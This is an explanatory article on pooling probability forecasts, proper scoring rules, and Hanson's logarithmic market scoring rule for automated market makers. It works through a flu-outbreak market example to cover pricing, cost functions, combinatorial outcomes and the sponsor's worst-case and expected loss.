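# Combining Forecasts with Automated Market Makers and the Logarithmic Scoring Rule

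## Probability forecasts, scoring rules and prediction markets

A prediction market is a market in which people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election or a company finishing a project on time. The price serves as a forecast. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 70 cents, the price suggests a probability of about 70%. In most of these markets, every buyer has to find a seller. An automated market maker is an algorithm that removes this need by quoting a price at all times and trading with anyone. It adjusts its price after each trade by a fixed formula. The best-known formula comes from the logarithmic scoring rule, which dates from the 1950s and was originally a way to reward a single forecaster for reporting an honest probability.

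A sponsor needs a way to combine forecasts when it has several and wants one. Suppose a health agency is planning for a flu outbreak and asks two epidemiologists how likely it is to arrive before the end of March. One says 0.8 and the other says 0.6, but the agency needs a single figure for its staffing plan.

### Why forecasters disagree

The right figure depends on why the two epidemiologists differ. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, contrast two extreme cases. Under informational symmetry, everyone has the same evidence and people differ only in how they interpret it. For example, both epidemiologists study the same surveillance tables, but one trusts the early counts more. Under informational asymmetry, each person has private evidence in addition to shared background evidence. For example, one epidemiologist has talked to hospitals in the north, and the other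 has seen laboratory results from the south. Real groups usually fall between these extremes, and discussion moves them towards symmetry as people share what they know.

Whether forecasters have the same information matters even when their forecasts agree. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, imagines a group whose members all give a hypothesis a probability of 70%. If they all have the same information, the group has good reason to adopt 70% too. If each member reached 70% through separate evidence, the group's probability may be much higher or lower.

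The right way to combine two forecasts depends on the prior the forecasters shared, as a calculation with odds shows (the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen). Suppose two forecasters start from a shared prior of 0.5, or odds of 1, and each then receives one piece of evidence, independent of the other's given whether the event happens. Each ends at 0.7, or odds of 7/3, so each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3. A person with both pieces would multiply twice and reach odds of 49/9, a probability of 0.84. If the shared prior were 0.9 and both forecasters still ended at 0.7, each would have received discouraging evidence, and a person with both pieces would fall to about 0.38.

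### Scoring a single forecaster

Before combining forecasts, the sponsor wants to know that they are honest. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that they often were not. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that forecasters facing a verification system might end up "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they thought would occur. He proposed a better scoring formula as a remedy.

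A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment from the probability she stated and what then happened. It is proper if stating her true belief maximises her expected payment under that belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected payment (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is never positive, and 0 is a perfect score. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has probability 0.8. If she reports 0.8, she expects

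0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.500.

If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she expects

0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.545.

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who reports a more extreme probability than they believe gains a little if the likely outcome happens and loses a lot if it doesn't. Whatever their belief p, they maximize their expected score by reporting it. The expected score of a report r is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p. The curve is concave, so that point is the maximum.

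The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast summed over the outcomes, so 0 is the best score and 2 is the worst. A forecast of 0.8 for an event scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if the event happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it does not. Brier illustrated the score with ten rain forecasts that averaged 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

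A third formula, the linear score, gives the forecaster the probability she assigned to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery point out that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal, as the expected scores of our forecaster with a belief of 0.8 show.

| Report | Logarithmic (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Linear (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.526 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
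| 0.8 | −0.500 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | −0.545 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | minus infinity | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With the linear score she does best by claiming certainty.

Authors define scoring rules with different signs and scales. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work treats scores as penalties, and for a yes-or-no event they define the Brier score as a single squared error, which is half of Brier's original. They also report that, among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice of rule matters because two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even over an unlimited number of questions. The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty more harshly, because assigning a probability of 0 to an event that then happens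 gives an infinitely bad score. With three or more outcomes, it is also the only proper rule under which the score depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome.

To turn a score into money, the sponsor multiplies it by a positive number b and adds a constant, neither of which changes the best report. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Robin Hanson (2003) writes the logarithmic payment for outcome i as a_i + b log(r_i), where r_i is the probability reported for i and a_i is a constant large enough to make taking part worthwhile. The result that honest reporting is best assumes the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the expected amount of money. A risk-averse forecaster may report probabilities that differ from her beliefs to even out her winnings, though paying in lottery tickets can in theory correct for that.

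### Pooling several forecasts

A sponsor who pays both epidemiologists by a proper scoring rule gets an honest probability from each. A forecast pool is a formula that combines these probabilities into one. The linear pool is their weighted average, so with equal weights, 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.70.

The logarithmic pool takes the weighted average of the forecasts' log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds, and converts it back to a probability. Here 0.8 has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.386, while 0.6 has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405. Their average is 0.896, which gives odds of 2.449 and a probability of 0.710. With several outcomes, the pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the same answer when there are two outcomes. The linear and logarithmic pools nearly agree in this example, but they can differ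 more when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.5 give 0.745 in the linear pool and 0.909 in the logarithmic pool, and a single forecast of 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0 regardless of the other forecasts.

Neither pool has every property one might want. Hanson cites a result from the pooling literature about three reasonable-looking conditions: events that every forecaster considers independent remain independent in the pool, updating on new evidence before or after pooling gives the same answer, and dropping a variable before or after pooling makes no difference. A pool that meets any two of these conditions must copy one forecaster and ignore the rest.

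The logarithmic pool meets the condition on updating. Suppose both epidemiologists learn of a test result that is twice as likely if the outbreak is coming, which doubles everyone's odds. The logarithmic pool gives 0.830 whether the forecasts are pooled before or after updating, while the linear pool gives 0.824 in one order and 0.819 in the other. Someone who controls when the test result comes out could therefore shift the linear pool slightly. The linear pool's advantage is that its probability for an event depends only on what people said about that event, so nobody can shift it by adding other events to the list.

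Both pools are averages, so they can never leave the range of the forecasts that go into them. Pooling 0.8 and 0.6 can never produce more than 0.8. That suits people who have read the same evidence differently. But if the two epidemiologists started from 0.5 and hold independent private evidence, multiplying their odds gives 4 × 1.5 = 6, a probability of 0.857. Forecasters try to recover some of the difference by extremizing, which means pushing the pooled probability away from 0.5. However, the sponsor cannot tell from the stated probabilities alone whether the epidemiologists read the same evidence differently or hold independent evidence.

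### Securities, prices and the order book

A prediction market combines forecasts by letting people react to one another. They trade a security, a contract that pays 1 if a stated event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose the price is 0.70. Someone who believes the event has probability 0.8 values the security at 0.80 on average, so she expects to gain 0.10 on each share she buys. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects to gain 0.10 on each share he sells, because he collects 0.70 now and expects to pay out 0.60 on average. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the price settles where the two balance.

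Such prices respond quickly to news. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe a security on the betting exchange Tradesports that would pay $100 if Admiral John Poindexter, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lost his post by the end of August 2003. Early prices implied a 40% chance. On July 31, within minutes of the first reports that he was about to resign, the price jumped to around $80. It drifted back towards $50 during August because the reports had given no date, then closed at $96 on the day he announced that he would leave on August 29.

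In 2004 the economist Charles Manski questioned the logical basis for reading a market price as a probability, and showed that the price can be far from traders' average belief. In his model, traders are risk-neutral and stake all their money. At a price of 0.33, a dollar buys three shares but covers the possible loss on selling only one and a half, so the market balances only if there are twice as many sellers as buyers. A price of 0.33 then means that two-thirds of the traders believe the probability is below 0.33, but their average belief could still lie anywhere in a wide range.

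Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of more cautious traders. If each trader maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, and wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the mean belief exactly. Two equally wealthy traders with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6 would produce a price of 0.70, the same as the linear pool. If wealth and belief are related, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. With other plausible attitudes to risk, the gap between price and mean belief was usually small, and it was widest for prices near 0 and 1. Staking everything is odd behaviour, so their model seems the better guide to ordinary traders. However, it treats beliefs as fixed and leaves out what a trader might learn from the price.

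Most prediction markets set prices as stock exchanges do, with an order book (also called a continuous double auction). Traders post offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price, and the offers stay in the book until somebody accepts them. Suppose the best offer to buy is at 0.66 and the best offer to sell is at 0.74. A trader who thinks the event has a probability of 0.72 would accept neither, but she can post her own offer to buy at 0.70. If somebody accepts, she puts in 0.70, the seller puts in 0.30, and whoever is right collects the total of 1. The exchange takes no risk because the losing traders fund the winners' profits.

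### Thin markets and the reluctance to bet

An order book works well when many people want to trade the same thing at the same time. Otherwise the market is thin, with few traders or few standing offers, and a person with useful information may find nobody to trade with. Hanson gives the example of an event that one person knows something about, while everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. Nobody will take the other side of that person's trade, so an order book cannot extract the information.

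Posting an offer and waiting for a trading partner is risky. If a trader offers to sell a contract at 0.70 and news then makes the event more likely, the first person to hear it can buy the contract for less than it is now worth. Traders also cannot cover every question a sponsor might ask. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 joint outcomes, and traders will concentrate on a few of them.

Even a market with many participants may see no trade. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a version of this result, known as the no-trade theorem, in 1982. Once traders have insured themselves against the risks they care about, a further bet only moves money between them. Suppose a trader believes an event has probability 0.8 and sees an offer to sell, at 0.70, a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. If she and the seller are rational and began with the same prior, she infers that he presumably knows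 something that makes 0.70 a good price for him, and she lowers her estimate. The seller reasons the same way about anyone eager to buy. In the end neither expects to profit, so they don't trade, even though each had useful information.

People do trade in real markets. Some bet for fun, some overrate themselves, and some want to show off what they know. Chen and Pennock (2010) note in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that such traders give the well-informed a reason to take part. The theorem also depends on a common prior, and people who read the same evidence differently, and know that they do, can each expect to win. Hanson doubts, however, that a sponsor could generate much more of this activity for a new market without taking it from existing ones. The theorem is also most restrictive where disagreement comes from private information, which is the information a sponsor would most like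 to buy.

### Joining the scoring rule to the market

A scoring rule can get a single person to reveal what she thinks, because the sponsor pays for the answer and no counterparty is needed, but when many people answer, it leaves the sponsor with differing forecasts. An order book combines many opinions into one price, but trading can stall when there are few participants.

Hanson proposed merging the two in his 2003 article and in a January 2002 working paper, later published as *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). Under what he called a market scoring rule, anyone may change the single current forecast at any time. The person who changes it receives the scoring-rule payment for the new forecast and takes on the obligation to pay whoever made the previous one. A lone participant faces an ordinary scoring rule, while multiple participants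 in effect trade with an automated market maker whose price is the current forecast. The sponsor's expected loss is the traders' expected gain, so even a rational trader who distrusts everybody else's motives has a reason to take part.

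## Pricing trades with the logarithmic scoring rule

### Replacing the current probability

Suppose the health agency sets up a market scoring rule for the outbreak and posts an opening probability. When March is over, each participant receives the score of the probability she posted, minus the score of the one she replaced. Under the logarithmic rule, a participant who moves the probability of outcome i from p_i to p′_i receives

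b ln(p′_i) − b ln(p_i) = b ln(p′_i / p_i)

if outcome i occurs. If she lowered the probability of what then happened, this amount is negative and she pays it. The number b is the liquidity parameter. It scales every payment, and in a market for shares it sets how many shares it takes to move the price.

Let b be 100 and the opening price 0.50, and call the two epidemiologists Alice, who believes 0.80, and Bob, who believes 0.60. Alice arrives first. She has no control over the score of the probability she replaces, so she does best, as under any proper rule, by posting what she believes. Her options look like this:

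| Alice moves the price to | Outbreak | No outbreak | Her expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +18.23 | −22.31 | 10.12 |
| 0.70 | +33.65 | −51.08 | 16.70 |
| 0.80 | +47.00 | −91.63 | 19.27 |
| 0.90 | +58.78 | −160.94 | 14.83 |

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which uses the same mechanism, calls the price at which such a trader stops the "myopically optimal price". It equals her belief if she is risk-neutral and myopic, meaning she considers only the result of the current trade. Traders who dislike risk or have little money stop before the price reaches their belief.

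Assuming Alice's trade does not change his belief, Bob then moves the price from 0.80 to 0.60. If the outbreak occurs, his payoff is 100 ln(0.60/0.80) = −28.77. If it does not, he gains 69.31.

The market maker's position follows by addition. If the outbreak comes, it pays Alice 47.00 and collects 28.77 from Bob, a loss of 18.23. If not, it collects 91.63 from Alice and pays Bob 69.31, a gain of 22.31. Alice's score cancels out of both sums, because the maker owes it to her and Bob owes it to the maker. With any number of traders, all the scores cancel except the first and the last, and the maker's net payment is

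b ln(closing probability of outcome i) − b ln(opening probability of outcome i).

The agency's total payment for these two trades is 100 ln(0.60/0.50) = 18.23 if the event occurs and 100 ln(0.40/0.50) = −22.31 if it does not. A thousand trades that moved the price from 0.50 to 0.60 would cost the agency the same, so it can cap its loss in advance.

Some participants will end up owing money, so Hanson requires every participant to show that she can pay, for example by depositing the most she could lose. Alice deposits 91.63 and Bob 28.77.

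### The same market in shares

Traders are used to buying and selling and may find it odd to rewrite a probability, so the mechanism can run as a share market instead. Chen and Pennock (2012) argue in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, first presented in 2007, that this version is the most natural to implement. The market maker offers one security for each outcome, tracks the number q_i of shares of outcome i that traders hold, and calculates every charge from a cost function C(q).

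The cost function follows from the scoring rule. Let M be the total money that traders have paid in. If outcome i occurs, they collect q_i and their joint profit is q_i − M. Under the scoring rule, their joint profit is the closing score minus the opening score. With n outcomes that all open at a probability of 1/n, the two are equal if

q_i − M = b ln(p_i) + b ln(n).

Solving for the probability gives p_i = exp((q_i − M)/b) / n. The probabilities must sum to 1, and that condition fixes M:

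M = b ln(sum of exp(q_j/b)) − b ln(n).

The first term is the cost function of the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR):

C(q) = b ln(sum of exp(q_j/b)).

The second term, b ln(n), is the value of C when nobody has bought anything. So the money collected always equals the rise in C since the opening, and a trader who buys a bundle of r_i shares of each outcome pays C(q + r) − C(q). A negative r_i stands for a sale. Putting M back into the formula for p_i gives the price:

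p_i = exp(q_i/b) / (sum of exp(q_j/b)).

This is also the slope of C with respect to q_i, the cost per share of a very small purchase. A larger purchase costs the integral of this price over the shares bought.

The two versions also pay each trader identically. Taking logarithms in the price formula gives b ln(p_i) = q_i − C(q), so a trader who buys r and moves the price from p to p′ makes

r_i − [C(q + r) − C(q)] = b ln(p′_i) − b ln(p_i)

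if outcome i occurs. The left side is her profit in the share market and the right side is her payment under the scoring rule.

Alice wants to raise the price to 0.80. No one holds any "no" shares, so the price formula requires exp(q/100) = 4, which gives q = 138.63. She buys 138.63 "yes" shares and pays 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2 = 91.63. The first shares cost about 0.50 each and the last about 0.80, for an average of 0.66. Bob wants to lower the price to 0.60, which requires exp(q/100) = 1.5 and q = 40.55. He sells 98.08 shares short and receives 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2.5 = 69.31, but he must pay 98.08 if the outbreak happens.

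| | "Yes" shares | Money paid in | Profit if outbreak | Profit if no outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 138.63 | 91.63 | +47.00 | −91.63 |
| Bob | −98.08 | −69.31 | −28.77 | +69.31 |
| Market maker | −40.55 | −22.31 | −18.23 | +22.31 |

Bob could also have bought 98.08 "no" shares for 28.77, and his profit or loss would have been the same whether or not the event happened. A "yes" share and a "no" share together always pay 1, so the maker charges 1 for the pair. Selling a share on one side is therefore the same as buying a share on the other and receiving 1 in cash.

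A real market provides a second check on the formula. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US intelligence forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, ran LMSR markets in play money with prices from 0 to 100. It used software from Inkling Markets, which set b at 250 for every question based on its experience. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that buying 100 shares in a new market moves the price from 50 to 59.87. The formula gives the same result, since exp(0.4) / (exp(0.4) + 1) = 0.5987. The paper gives an average price of 55.02 per share, but the formula gives 54.97. With b at 100, the same purchase would have moved the price to 73.11.

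The notation for these formulas varies between papers. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* multiplies the share counts by a parameter η in its price formula, so η is 1/b and a larger η makes the price move more. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) uses the form C(q) = b ln(exp((q + a)/b) + 1) for a yes-or-no question with a single security, where a sets the opening price. Setting a = 0 gives an opening price of 0.50. To open at 0.20 with b = 100, the sponsor sets a to 100 ln(0.20/0.80) = −138.63.

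### Conditions on a cost function

The logarithmic formula is one of many that could run such a market. In *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) worked out which pricing methods satisfy some reasonable requirements, without first assuming that a cost function exists.

Abernethy and colleagues first require path independence, which means that splitting a purchase into pieces must not change its total cost. They proved that any pricing method with this property has a cost function, because the charge can depend only on the share counts before and after the trade. If Alice buys her shares in two halves, for example, she pays 40.55 for the first and 51.08 for the second, which again makes 91.63.

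They also require that buying a bundle never makes the next identical bundle cheaper. For example, Alice's second half cost more than her first. This requirement makes C convex, or upward-curving. It also ensures that no trader can expect to profit both from buying a bundle and from selling it, so the direction of a trade reveals something about the trader's belief.

No arbitrage means that no purchase guarantees a profit. If the prices of "yes" and "no" summed to 0.95, anyone could buy one share of each and make a certain profit of 0.05. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, showed that prices are never negative and always sum to 1 if and only if the cost function C is differentiable, never falls as share counts rise, and rises by k when traders buy k shares of every outcome.

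The cost function must be differentiable so that traders can buy or sell a very small quantity at the same price. Markets that sell only whole shares lose a little information. At a price of 0.50 with b = 100, one share costs 0.50125 to buy and brings 0.49875 when sold, so a trader whose belief lies between those prices does not trade.

The last requirement is expressiveness, which means that traders can move prices as close as they like to any belief. It protects the sponsor as well as the forecast. Suppose a market maker capped its price at 0.90. A trader who was sure of the event could buy as many shares as she liked at 0.90 and make 0.10 on each, so the maker's loss would have no limit. Abernethy and colleagues proved the general version of this result. Dropping the no-arbitrage condition, by contrast, need not raise the maker's worst-case loss if the opening prices are coherent, because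 other traders pay for the guaranteed profits.

### From a cost function to a scoring rule and back

Every cost function of this kind has a partner, its convex conjugate R, which is a function of probabilities. The two satisfy

C(q) = the largest value, over all probability distributions p, of (sum of p_i q_i) − R(p),

and the distribution that gives the largest value is the market's price. For the LMSR, R(p) is b times the sum of p_i ln(p_i), which is the score that a forecaster with belief p expects from reporting it honestly.

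After Alice has bought 138.63 shares, the expression is 158.13 at a probability of 0.70, 160.94 at 0.80 and 157.27 at 0.90. The maximum is at the market price, 0.80, and equals C, which is 100 ln 5. One way to read the formula is that the term with the shares moves the price towards the outcomes that people have bought, while R keeps it away from the extremes.

Chen and Vaughan used this link to prove that the equivalence between the two versions of the LMSR extends to other scoring rules. Under mild technical conditions, each strictly proper scoring rule corresponds to exactly one convex cost function, and a trade that moves the prices from p to p′ earns the same in both markets as long as all prices stay above zero. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design*, Agrawal, Delage and colleagues (2009) give a practical test for this equivalence, which they credit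 to Chen and Pennock. For every outcome i, the score must equal q_i − C(q) plus a constant, where the prices are the slopes of C and sum to 1.

The quadratic scoring rule, the Brier score turned into a reward, makes a useful contrast. It pays b(2p_i − sum of p_j²) if outcome i occurs. For a yes-or-no question its price function is a straight line,

price of "yes" = 0.5 + (q_yes − q_no) / 4b,

until it reaches 0 or 1. With b = 100, Alice needs 120 shares to reach 0.80 and pays 78 for them, so she gains 42 or loses 78. Near 0.50 the two rules move prices at the same rate, but towards the extremes they differ greatly.

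| Price move | Shares needed, logarithmic rule | Shares needed, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 40.5 | 40 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 98.1 | 80 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 155.8 | 60 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 165.1 | 16 |
| 0.99 to 1 | no finite number | 4 |

Under the quadratic rule, a trader can push the price from 0.50 to 1 by risking 150 to win 50. No trade can move an LMSR price to 0 or 1, and the scoring-rule version has to forbid reports of 0 because they risk an infinite penalty. A sponsor who worries about rash certainty therefore has some reason to prefer the logarithmic rule, although traders will need to buy many more shares to bring the price of a nearly certain event close to 1.

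In the LMSR, a trader's expected profit under the true probability is b times the difference between the expected logarithmic score of her probability and that of the old price. If the true chance of an outbreak is 0.70, Alice's trade earns 5.41 on average, even though her 0.80 is too high. If it is 0.60, the trade loses 8.45 on average. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that this link between accuracy and profit depends on the automated market maker. In an order book, a forecaster who is more accurate than the price can still lose money by choosing the wrong number of shares.

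### Bets on one event given another

The quadratic rule shares most of the logarithmic rule's good properties, so the main reason to prefer the logarithmic rule is how it behaves when a market covers several related events. In Hanson's weather example, suppose that a market covers rain on Monday and rain on Tuesday, and that Alice has a view only on whether rain on Monday leads to rain on Tuesday. She can bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday by buying shares that pay if it rains on both days and selling shares that pay if it rains only on Monday. She arranges the trade so that she neither gains nor loses if Monday is dry.

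Let the opening prices be 0.25 for rain on both days, 0.25 for rain on Monday only and 0.50 for a dry Monday. Given a wet Monday, the chance of rain on Tuesday is therefore 0.50, and Alice thinks it should be 0.80. With b = 100, the LMSR and the quadratic rule respond differently to her bet:

| | Opening price | After her bet, logarithmic | After her bet, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.378 |
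| Rain on Monday only | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.094 |
| Dry Monday | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.528 |

Under both rules, the probability of rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday is now 0.80. Under the logarithmic rule, the probability of rain on Monday stays at 0.50. Alice gains 47.00 if it rains on both days, loses 91.63 if it rains only on Monday, and breaks even if Monday is dry. She has therefore made the same bet as in the outbreak market, but conditional on rain on Monday. Under the quadratic rule, the probability of rain on Monday falls from 0.50 to 0.47, although she took no risk on Monday's weather and may know nothing about it.

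A logarithmic payment depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. If a trader breaks even in outcome i, then b ln(p′_i/p_i) = 0, so the price of that outcome has not moved. A trade that breaks even whenever Monday is dry therefore leaves the probabilities of a dry and a wet Monday unchanged. The quadratic payment also depends on the sum of the squared probabilities, which changes when any price changes, so the prices of the break-even outcomes have to shift to keep the trader's payment at zero.

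Hanson proved that a bet on A given B in an LMSR market leaves the probability of B unchanged. It also leaves unchanged the probability of any third event given that A and B both happen, that only B happens, or that B does not happen. If the market treats Wednesday's weather as independent of Monday's once Tuesday's is known, Alice's bet preserves that independence. He also proved the converse: with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule always leaves the probability of B unchanged. This property, which he calls modularity, lets people specialise, because an expert on how A depends on B can correct that link without changing someone else's estimate of B.

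An outright bet changes the prices of related events, as it should. Suppose market prices imply a 0.50 chance of rain on Monday, the same chance on Tuesday, and a 0.80 chance that the two days will match. A trader who bets on rain on Tuesday and raises its price to 0.80 also raises the price of rain on Monday to 0.68. If the two days had separate markets, Monday's price would not change unless somebody noticed the connection and traded in both.

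### Pricing very many outcomes

Pricing a trade on a yes-or-no question takes only two exponentials and a logarithm. Pricing is harder for combined outcomes, because the LMSR's price formula sums over every possible combination. A race with 10 horses has 3,628,800 possible finishing orders, and a race with 20 has about 2.4 billion billion.

Algebra does not remove the difficulty in general. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that exact LMSR pricing is #P-hard for bets on rankings, even if traders may bet only that a given horse will finish in a given position. #P is the class of problems that count the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them, and nobody knows a fast method for solving one. Pricing is also #P-hard for bets that one horse will beat another and for bets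 on combinations of yes-or-no events. For bets on a horse's finishing position, an exchange that only matches traders with one another can run quickly, so the difficulty comes from having to quote a price for every bet.

Hossain, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities*, showed that the LMSR can price bets without going through every outcome if and only if the set of available bets has a bounded VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of outcomes that the bets can split in every possible way. Bets that a share price will fall within some range have a VC dimension of 2, and the time to price one grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. For ranges of two quantities at once, such as two share prices, their method takes time proportional to the square root of the number of outcomes. They argue that a much faster method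 for the LMSR is unlikely, but they found one for the quadratic rule, so a designer may have to choose between the speed of the quadratic rule and the modularity of the LMSR. Csikós and Mustafa (2026), in *Low-Crossing Spanning Paths via Quasi-Uniform Sampling and their Applications*, have since reduced the time needed to set up such a market. With two quantities and about as many available bets as outcomes, it now grows roughly with the square of the number of outcomes instead of the cube.

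The other option is approximation. Chen and colleagues adapted an algorithm for learning rankings to produce approximate LMSR prices, with a guaranteed limit on the market maker's loss. Abernethy and colleagues designed a market maker for bets on which of two competitors will rank higher. It checks only a manageable set of constraints, such as that the prices of "A beats B" and "B beats A" sum to 1. Prices can therefore reach combinations that no set of beliefs could justify, and a trader who spots one can make a guaranteed profit at other traders' expense by moving the prices back.

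## Budgeting the subsidy and the worst-case loss

A sponsor who sets up an LMSR market should expect to lose money on it. That expected loss gives rational traders a reason to take part, and Chen and Pennock describe it as the cost of gathering information. The LMSR lets the sponsor fix its maximum loss before anybody trades.

### The most the sponsor can lose

Because the scores of successive traders cancel, the market maker's net payment if outcome i occurs is b ln(closing probability of i / opening probability of i). The closing probability cannot exceed 1, so the payment cannot exceed

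b ln(1 / opening probability of i).

When all n outcomes open at 1/n, this limit is b ln(n) whichever outcome occurs. For the health agency's outbreak market, with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, it is 100 ln 2 = 69.31. If the outbreak occurs, the agency loses 68.31 at a closing price of 0.99 and 69.21 at 0.999. No finite purchase takes an LMSR price to 1, so the loss approaches the limit without reaching it. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) prove in *Who Aggregates Information?* that b ln(n) is the exact worst case in this sense, so the loss could exceed any smaller cap.

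In the share version, the loss levels off because the maker loses less on each share as the price rises. A share that sells for 0.70 and then pays 1 costs the maker 0.30. Chen and Pennock add up these losses for every share the maker could sell and get the area between the price curve and a horizontal line at 1. In the agency's market, if the outbreak comes, the maker loses about 0.50 on each of the first "yes" shares but less than a cent on each share sold after the price reaches 0.99. Its total loss is 47.00 after selling 138.63 shares, 68.64 after 500 and 69.31 after 1,000.

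Unequal opening prices raise the worst-case loss, which occurs when the outcome with the lowest opening price happens. If the agency opens the market with an outbreak priced at 0.10, it could lose up to 100 ln 10 = 230.26 if an outbreak occurs, but at most 100 ln(1/0.9) = 10.54 if March is quiet. An opening price of 0.01 would raise the worst-case loss to 460.52.

A sponsor may still prefer the uneven opening because it can cost less on average. Hanson showed that a sponsor minimises her expected payment by opening the market at her own beliefs. Suppose the agency thinks an outbreak has probability 0.10 and expects traders to become certain of the answer before the market closes. If it opens at 0.10, its expected cost is

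0.10 × 230.26 + 0.90 × 10.54 = 32.51.

The agency's average loss is b times the entropy of the opening prices. Entropy measures uncertainty and equals minus the sum of p_i ln(p_i). If the agency opens at 0.50, it loses 69.31 whichever outcome occurs. It has to choose between a lower average loss and a lower maximum loss.

### The bound for other cost functions

Other pricing formulas have a similar limit, which comes from the convex conjugate R, the function of probabilities that is paired with each cost function. For a market that opens with no shares sold, Abernethy and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss is at most

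(largest value of R when one outcome is certain) − (smallest value of R over all probability distributions).

For the LMSR, R(p) is b times the sum of p_i ln(p_i). It equals 0 when one outcome is certain and reaches its minimum, −b ln(n), when all outcomes are equally likely, so the difference is b ln(n). For the quadratic rule, R(p) is b times the sum of p_i², and the difference is b(n − 1)/n. With b = 100, the quadratic rule's worst-case loss is 50 for two outcomes and 90 for ten, and it never exceeds 100. The LMSR's worst-case loss grows slowly but without limit as the number of outcomes increases.

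Abernethy and colleagues also give a tighter limit on the loss once a market has closed. It subtracts a divergence, which measures how far the closing prices were from what happened. For the LMSR, the divergence is b ln(1/closing probability of the outcome that occurred). If the market closes at 0.60 after Alice and Bob have traded, and the outbreak comes, the agency keeps 51.08 of its 69.31 and loses 18.23.

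*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) gives the limit for a market that opens with nonzero share counts q⁰ as the largest value of R when one outcome is certain, plus C(q⁰), minus the smallest payout on q⁰. To open at 0.10, the agency sets the "yes" count to −219.72 and the "no" count to 0. The limit is then 0 + 10.54 − (−219.72), which is again 230.26.

### What the money buys

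The worst case says little about the likely cost. Suppose the closing price is the true probability. Averaging the maker's loss over the outcomes gives

expected loss = b × sum of p_i ln(p_i / p⁰_i),

where p is the closing distribution and p⁰ the opening one. The sum is the relative entropy between them, a measure of how far the closing prices have moved from the opening ones. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, use this identity to analyse markets on combinations of events. In the running example, the expected loss is 0.60 × 18.23 − 0.40 × 22.31 = 2.01.

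| Closing price | Loss if outbreak | Loss if no outbreak | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 18.23 | −22.31 | 2.01 |
| 0.80 | 47.00 | −91.63 | 19.27 |
| 0.90 | 58.78 | −160.94 | 36.81 |
| 0.99 | 68.31 | −391.20 | 63.71 |

The agency therefore pays for movement away from its own starting guess. If nobody has a reason to move the price, it pays nothing.

The market maker loses money on average only if trading brings the price closer to the true probability. Its expected loss is b times the relative entropy from the true probability to the opening price, minus b times the relative entropy from the true probability to the closing price. If the true chance of an outbreak is 0.80 and the market closes at 0.60, the agency's expected loss is 10.12, about half of what it would be if the market closed at 0.80. If the true chance is 0.50 and the market still closes at 0.60,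 the traders have made the forecast worse, and the agency expects to gain 2.04. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) extends this result to other cost functions by replacing relative entropy with a divergence built from the cost function. It shows that this divergence also measures how much the market maker values a trader's information.

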